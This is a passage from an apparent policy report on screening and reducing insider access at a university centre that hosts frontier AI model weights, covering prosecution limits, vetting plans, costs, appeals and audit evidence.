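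Stronger laws could apply to weights on a classified machine. If scientists retrained a commercial model on weapons data, the new version would probably contain Restricted Data, although running the original on Venado would not make it a nuclear secret. A person who took the retrained version could be charged under the laws that prosecutors used against Mascheroni and Oakley.

### Why prosecution comes too late

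A 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The FBI arrested Ding more than 21 months after his first alleged upload, and the judge sentenced him more than four years after it. Police working ten times as fast would still have taken more than two months to arrest him, too long to stop someone from copying a model.

A court can order a thief to hand over a drive, and a 2016 federal civil law lets a judge order the seizure of stolen trade secrets in extraordinary circumstances without notifying the other side first. These orders might work if the only copy is still in the thief's home, but they do nothing about a second copy on a server overseas, and nobody can prove that no second copy exists. According to the indictment, Ding signed a statement for Google in December 2023 that he had deleted the company's information from his personal accounts, while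 he still had the earlier uploads. Lee's plea bargain gave him good reason to help investigators find his tapes, but they were never found.

Suspects can also leave the country once they are confronted. Prosecutors accused Ali Alzabarah, an engineer at Twitter, of looking up users' private data for Saudi officials, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Twitter confronted him in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, nearly four years before charges became public. A centre that suspects an administrator should cut off their access to the weights and contact the developer, its own lawyers and the FBI before it confronts the person.

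The threat of prison may still deter some people, but sentences vary so much that it is hard to say how strong the threat is. Ding got a day less than a year. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company that developed missile-detection technology, pleaded guilty to one trade secret count and got 46 months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for central California. A thief who expects a foreign government to pay well and plans to be abroad before anyone checks the logs has little reason to fear either sentence.

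Prosecutors can do much more if the host has kept good evidence of which account read the files, who was using it, where the copy went, and what the person had agreed to when they got access. The centre should keep protected logs for years, because Lee's transfers were more than five years old when the FBI found them. It also needs to settle in the hosting agreement who calls the FBI, since the developer owns the weights, but the university owns the logs and the machine room, and the suspect is a member of the university.

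## A worked screening plan for a university centre hosting frontier weights

The police and courts are unlikely to get a stolen model back, so a host has to prevent the copying. Before ordering background checks on any of its 400 insiders, the example centre should find out who could take the weights and remove the access nobody needs, because checks are more useful once fewer people need one. Then it can choose a check for each remaining role, set rules for people whose checks are unfinished, and name someone to hear appeals.

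### Who could take the weights

The centre should build its screening list from access records for its machines and doors rather than from job titles, because an administrator who moved to a teaching post in spring may still have a working account. The list should include every account that can read the weights, every person who can change the software, keys or access list, and every badge that opens the server room.

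At the example centre, 100 people have privileged or physical access. The other 300 are research staff and graduate students with query accounts.

Some people control access indirectly. Whoever runs the login directory can create an account on the machines that hold the weights, and whoever programs the door badges can let someone into the room. A clerk in the campus badge office may not be among the 400.

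Assigning a risk level to each post, as well as assessing the person in it, helps ensure that a replacement gets the same check. Federal agencies use a shared tool, the Position Designation System, to set each post's risk level, according to ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024).

### From 100 people to 12

The table shows one way to cut the number of people who can reach the weights or their machines without someone watching.

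| Role | Before | After | What the centre changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 24 | 6 | A separate team runs the weights machines |
| Security and key-custody staff | 6 | 3 | Three hold shares of the key; the others read logs but cannot reach the weights |
| Technicians and guards | 30 | 3 | Most power and cooling equipment moves outside the locked room |
| Contractor engineers | 40 | 0 | Staff escort every visit and open remote sessions one job at a time |
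| Total | 100 | 12 | |

The other 18 administrators keep running the rest of the supercomputer, so the machines holding the weights need their own login directory, backups and management network. If the 18 still control any of these, 30 people in practice have access to the weights, even if the centre's official list is shorter.

Small teams create practical problems. If two of the six administrators are on call at any time, each is on call one week in three. If using the key requires two of the three custodians, the centre cannot approve new software when one is on holiday and another is ill. The developer could hold a spare key share to cover such absences.

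Guards patrol outside the room. In a fire they should go in without waiting for anyone, and the centre can check the seals on the racks afterwards.

### Why the cuts come before the checks

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting to work for a thief. With 100 people over five years, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With 12 people it is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%.

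Vetting alone would be unlikely to match this. If checks stopped half of the people who would have helped a thief, the figure for 100 people would fall only to 22%. To reach 6%, the checks would have to stop 88% of them, and there is no evidence that any screening programme does that well. Combining the two measures, with 12 people and checks that stop half, lowers the chance to about 3%.

The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, and the real rate could be far lower. But at any low rate, the chance of trouble is roughly proportional to the number of people, so going from 100 people to 12 cuts it by a factor of about eight.

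The calculation also fails when someone is deliberately recruiting. It treats each person's risk as independent, which is reasonable for debts and grudges, but a foreign service picks its targets. If it approached all 12 people, with a one in ten chance of success each time, it would have a 72% chance of recruiting at least one. With 100 people to approach, it would almost certainly succeed. The cut therefore still helps, but the 6% figure no longer applies.

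Insiders may also recruit each other. If the 12 people act independently, the chance that two or more of them help a thief within five years is about 0.2%. If anyone who helped a thief had a one in five chance of recruiting a colleague, that figure would rise to more than 1%. This matters because the centre's two-person rules depend on colleagues not colluding.

A short list also makes each person on it a more attractive target. The centre should keep the 12 names off its website and tell those people whom to call if a stranger approaches or threatens them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo calls for clear arrangements of this kind between AI companies and government agencies, and adds that people who could undermine important systems on their own may eventually need special protection.

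### Two plans for the same centre

The ordinary plan below is meant to protect against criminals and insiders with their own motives, roughly the attackers in SL3. The state plan is meant to protect against a government that makes stealing the weights a priority, and it borrows from the SL5 draft. Both plans assume that the centre has already made the cuts.

| Role | Plan | Check before access | Recheck | Escort in the weights room | Approval |
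|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators (6) | Ordinary | Identity, criminal and credit records, seven years of employers, independent references | Records yearly; the rest every five years | None, but two people to open a rack | A second person for exports, access changes and new code |
| | State | Government investigation, or a private one with interviews | Every 13 months, plus continuous vetting if available | Never alone | A randomly chosen colleague and a key custodian for any operation on the weights |
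| Key custodians (3) | Ordinary | Same as administrators | Same as administrators | An administrator goes with them | Two custodians to change the approved software |
| | State | Same as administrators | Every 13 months | Never alone | Two custodians and the developer |
| Technicians and guards (3 unescorted, 27 others) | Ordinary | Same as administrators for the three; campus check for the rest | Yearly for the three; every five years for the rest | One of the three goes with the others | A work order, and two people to open a rack |
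| | State | Same as administrators for the three; campus check for the rest | Every 13 months for the three; yearly for the rest | Never alone; two vetted staff with the others | A work order that a custodian has signed |
| Contractor engineers (40) | Ordinary | The supplier's own check, if the centre has seen it, or a campus check | Yearly | Always | An administrator opens, watches and closes each remote session |
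| | State | The same, for named engineers whom staff have met in person | Yearly | Always, by two vetted staff | No remote sessions; two people approve any firmware |
| Graduate students (180) | Ordinary | Identity in person, campus check | At each new appointment | No entry | One reviewer for code they submit |
| | State | The same, plus a review of foreign ties for sensitive experiments | Yearly for sensitive experiments | No entry | Two reviewers for code they submit |
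| Visitors | Ordinary | Identity document and a named host | Every visit | Always | A guest account that ends with the visit |
| | State | Names a week ahead | Every visit | No entry | No account |

The 120 research staff follow the same rules as graduate students, because a professor with a query account can do no more to the weights than a student with one.

Technicians with unescorted access get the same check as administrators because they could tamper with the machines. That includes the credit check, where state law allows it.

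Calling employers and references every five years is a compromise between cost and the risk of missing something. Thiergart and colleagues propose the 13-month interval.

Protecting weights from a state takes more than staff rules. Thiergart and colleagues also call for a windowless room with interlocking doors at each entrance, shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices and a network with no outside connection. Few university machine rooms come close to meeting these requirements, and rebuilding one could easily cost more than everything in the table.

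### Which students can work without deep vetting

Suppose that 150 of the 180 graduate students only send the model questions, 20 retrain it for their own subjects, and 10 study how it works internally.

The 150 can keep working through the query interface. If the developer already sells access to the model, a student account offers little beyond what a paying customer can get. The centre still needs to limit how many questions each account can send, because someone could use the answers to train an imitation of the model.

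The 20 people who retrain the model can upload their data to a service that does the training on the protected machines. They can then query the new version without ever receiving a copy of it.

The ten who study the model's internals are the hard case. They can write their programs on a published model, submit the finished code for review, as the two-person rules already require, and get back the measurements they asked for. The centre should limit the size of those results. At one gigabyte a day per account, one person would need 2,000 days to take out a 2-terabyte model. But if the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, ten students working together could take them out in 50 days. The centre should therefore limit the total output from the machines as well as the output to each account.

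With these arrangements, none of the 180 needs a deep check to protect the weights. Some experiments will be too slow or awkward to run this way. If the centre gave five researchers direct access, it would have to vet 17 people instead of 12, and the five-year chance in the earlier calculation would rise from 6% to about 8%. Good research may justify that increase, but the developer should agree to it first.

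#### Sensitive experiments and unreleased models

The model's outputs pose a separate problem. Khawam and Schnabel propose a deeper review for anyone who queries an unreleased model, or who tests a model's knowledge of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the centre hosted an unreleased model, all 300 researchers and students would need that review. A centre that wants to keep its checks light should therefore ask for a model that is already on sale.

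The review looks for regular travel to certain countries, business ties, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens. Read literally, the criterion on contact with citizens would flag every Chinese student who calls family in China. Reviewers would do better to ask about contact with governments, armed forces and employers.

Foreign students may also need an export licence. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export to that person's country. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Other industries log who opened which files. Khawam and Schnabel argue that AI developers should instead log what users ask a model and what it answers, because a model can produce controlled information on demand. A university that does the same should tell its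 users, because the logs will contain a lot of unpublished research.

### While the checks run

The simplest precaution is to finish all 12 deep checks before the developer delivers the weights. After that, the centre needs interim rules only for replacement staff.

Government practice is more permissive. The Performance Accountability Council estimates from incomplete agency data that about 80% of the people federal agencies vet can start work on a preliminary decision. That decision is based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick searches. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a jobs board for people with clearances, reports that the average wait for a preliminary decision in early 2026 was 23 days for high-risk positions and eight days for moderate-risk positions.

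A university can likewise let staff start early without giving them early access to the weights. A new administrator could train on a duplicate system that runs a published model, query the hosted model, and enter the server room with an escort. They should not have a login on the machines that hold the weights, a share of the key, or the power to approve a colleague's request.

Interim status should end automatically after 90 days unless the official in charge renews it and records why. Otherwise it can last for years without anyone deciding that it should. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Transportation Security Administration failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. In some cases the agency had a notice that should have disqualified a worker, but nobody acted on it and the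 worker's badge stayed active for months.

### Refusals and appeals

One named official should decide who gets access. The university's research security officer would be a suitable choice, as long as that person does not run projects on the machine. A hiring manager can supply information but should not make the decision, because they have too much interest in filling the post.

Appeals could go to a panel of three: a senior academic from another department, an employment lawyer and a security officer from a different university. The applicant should see the reasons, have a chance to correct them, and get an answer within 15 working days. Access stays suspended in the meantime, and pay continues.

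If the official turns someone down, the refusal should bar them only from the weights. An administrator can still work on the rest of the supercomputer, and a student can still use the query interface. Supervisors should plan for a possible refusal before the thesis starts, so that no student's degree depends on passing a security check.

The developer may want a veto, which is reasonable because it owns the weights. But it should have to give the panel its reasons. Otherwise, the university could enforce a decision that breaks discrimination law.

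### What it costs and how long it takes

A university cannot order an investigation from DCSA, but the agency's prices are a useful guide to the cost. It charges other agencies $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the person being vetted, $424 for an interview with someone who knows them and $275 for a record search, before processing fees (DCSA, 2025).

The ordinary plan's deep check might include four record searches (three employers and a university), three references, a $12 credit report and a $29 criminal check, for a total of $2,413 a person. The private version of the state plan adds an interview with the person and three more references, which brings the total to $4,824.

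The fees nuclear licence holders pay are the best published guide to what a private organisation would pay for a government investigation. Licence holders pay DCSA's price plus a 90.2% processing fee, according to eCFR. Under NRC's *Appendix A to Part 25*, a Q clearance would cost them about $11,203 and an L clearance about $865.

| | Ordinary plan | State plan, private checks | State plan, government checks |
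|---|---|---|---|
| Deep checks on 12 people | $29,000 | $58,000 | $134,000 |
| The same checks on all 100 | $241,000 | $482,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Likely wait | Three to four weeks | Perhaps two to three months | About eight months |

Campus checks for the other 388 people add little to the cost, less than $14,000 even at $35 each. Prices run from $7 for a student at Washington State University to about $35 for staff at the University of Washington, where people who have lived elsewhere may incur extra charges (*Background checks*, July 2026). Clemson University charges $13.50 for students and $24 for faculty (*Billing Rates*).

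Escorts probably cost more than vetting. If contractors spent 24 hours a week in the room, one escort would need 1,248 hours a year, or about 60% of a full-time job. The state plan requires two escorts, whose combined hours would exceed one full-time job. The centre can reduce these hours by grouping repairs into one or two days a week.

#### Why published waiting times disagree

The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 57 days for Top Secret investigations in early 2026. ClearanceJobs later reported an average of 243 days for defence contractors' staff. A planner should use the longer figure because it covers all cases from start to finish: 20 days to begin, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The 57 days cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases.

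AI could shorten the wait. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that a DCSA official said AI was cutting some background-check work from months to hours. The software makes many small decisions and passes them to a person. But the final decision takes more than half of the 243 days, so faster record searches alone would still leave a long wait.

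### How deep the checks should go

There is a good case for giving everyone with unescorted access a check as thorough as a government clearance. These people can act when nobody is there to stop them, and interviews with former colleagues can expose a false history that a record search would miss. Cost is not a serious objection for 12 people.

The problem is that many staff might not qualify for a clearance. A clearance requires a government sponsor and a job that needs access to secrets, as RAND explains in a study of federal vetting, and it normally requires American citizenship. Lisa Thiergart, the SL5 draft's lead author, has argued that clearances are too slow for the AI industry. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) adds that many technical staff at AI companies are not citizens and that some could not be replaced. Her account is informal, but many university centres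 have the same difficulty. A centre could probably find 12 citizens to run the machines that hold its weights, though they might not be its best people.

Khawam and Schnabel would match the check to what each person could do. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People with sensitive query access would also get the review of foreign contacts. The few who could move the weights or switch off the model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire, and the employer would judge the answers by an adapted version of the government's guidelines. The two plans above follow this approach because it applies the strictest checks to the people who could do the most harm. It depends on an accurate list of who can do what. If a centre has lost track of an old administrator account, it will give the account's holder the lightest check.

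Others argue that heavy vetting does more harm than good because it drives away talented people. Khawam and Schnabel, who support vetting, cite an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. If 45 new students arrived each year and each waited 243 days to start, the centre would lose about 30 student-years of research annually from delay alone. It would gain almost nothing, since students with query accounts cannot copy the weights. The argument is convincing for the 388 people without unescorted access but weak for the other 12, who would wait a few weeks under the ordinary plan.

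Nevo proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency and DCSA design a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, with changes to employment law where necessary. He argues that companies left alone will spend too little on security, because they suffer only part of the harm from a stolen model and fear falling behind their rivals. This applies even more to a university, which would lose little money if someone else's weights leaked.

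Government help could let a centre draw on intelligence records. A White House memorandum of June 2026 offered help, but it is unclear what has come of the offer. Involving the government might also delay screening. GAO found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every phase of the clearance process, and that Top Secret cases had generally taken longer each year from 2022 to 2025. If the government made a secret recommendation against an applicant, an appeals panel member with a clearance could read the reasons.

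The ordinary plan is right for most university centres. A centre that expects a determined state to try to steal its weights should probably not hold them. Nevo proposes small government pilot facilities that would run models without training them, and a national laboratory with cleared staff could do the same. University researchers could then query the model from their own offices.

### What an auditor should ask for

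An auditor should ask for records that the centre could not easily write the week before.

| Evidence | Sign that the plan exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| A list, taken from the machines that day, of every account that can read the weights | Accounts whose owners are not on the list of vetted staff |
| Badge dates next to the dates when checks finished | Badges that came before the results |
| The file of the longest-serving administrator | No check, because the policy covers only new hires |
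| All interim permissions, with end dates | "Temporary" access that is more than a year old |
| The last refusal, and the door log for that person since | A badge that still opens the door |
| The last five departures, with the hour when each account closed | Several accounts that closed together just before the audit |
| The supplier's check on one named engineer | A letter saying that all its staff have passed, with no date or details |
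| Appeal decisions and the panel members' training records | The same person decided the case and the appeal |
| A test in which someone with a real staff login tried to copy a dummy file | No test, or no changes after the thief succeeded |

The longest-serving administrator deserves particular attention because they may never have had a criminal check. The University of Washington, for example, requires one only for people hired since July 2007. The last row is based on Nevo's suggestion that the government run such tests on important AI systems every quarter. A university could reasonably manage one a year.

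The auditor can read all 12 deep files and sample the rest. If 19 of the other 388 people had no check on file, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

It also matters who the auditor works for. The SL5 draft allows an organisation's own security chief to certify its secure rooms, and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include whether this gives meaningful assurance. Britain uses outsiders to assess companies, through a scheme run from the Ministry of Defence that checks whether vetted staff in industry get the same continuing supervision and support as those in government (UK government, 2021). A university could ask the developer or another hosting facility to do the audit. The auditor should pick one of the 12 people, ask the centre to remove that person's access immediately, and time how long it takes.
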